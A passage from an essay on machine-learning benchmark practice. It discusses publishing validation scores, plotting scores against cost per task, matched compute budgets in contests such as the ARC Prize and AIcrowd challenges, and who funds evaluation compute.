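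Leaderboards could also publish each model's validation score beside its test score, as Dodge and colleagues recommend. On GLUE, the best models' test scores differed by about a tenth of a point, while one model's test and validation scores could differ by a point or more. Without published validation scores, a group that wants to check whether its copy of a method works has to compare test scores, which uses up one of its limited test submissions.

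### Scores beside costs

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and several commercial comparisons now plot each system's result against its cost per task. This also addresses the second step, but only for test-time compute.

A plot of this kind can also help with the problem in the third step, that smaller groups cannot reach or publish top results. In 2025, NVARC's 24% was well below Gemini's 54% on score alone, but a plot shows that it was the strongest result at $0.20 per puzzle, and a small group could aim to beat it without a large budget. A plot can't ensure, however, that reviewers and funders give the best cheap system as much credit as the best system overall.

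Dollar prices are also an imperfect measure of compute. A company can sell access at a loss or charge a premium for a popular model, and a university that runs a free model on its own GPU has no list price to report. Recording costs takes little work, but a group that wants its own point on such a plot still has to run the evaluation, which may be expensive.

### Matching budgets

Only a matched budget acts on the first step, that using more compute raises scores, because it stops entrants from using extra compute in the final run. It also gives evidence about the third step, since it shows which groups do well when all have the same allowance. Contests of this kind were popular in 2026, as the ARC Prize's 8,466 teams show, but companies still announced new models with scores from whatever budgets they chose.

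A fair cap is hard to set. Limits in hours favour fast code and fast hardware as well as good methods, and Liu and colleagues concluded that future contests might do better to count arithmetic operations. A 2026 contest unrelated to the ARC Prize, in which programs analyse simple neural networks, does this. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) sets a limit of about 2.2 trillion operations for each network. In the first phase, entrants could do some calculation outside the official counter and have it deducted from their budget. The second phase bans this. It also cuts submissions from 50 a day to 10, which limits how much a team can gain by repeated guessing.

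Someone also has to pay for the runs. Google gave the AutoDL organisers $100,000 in cloud credits for a contest in which only eight teams received a final ranking. Entrants still need their own compute for development, which organisers can subsidise. AIcrowd's *How to claim compute credits* describes a contest for game-playing AI that offers eligible teams $100 each, first come, first served. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that buys 40 hours on one H100. Teams qualify only after beating the baseline, so the credits go to groups that already had enough compute to do that.
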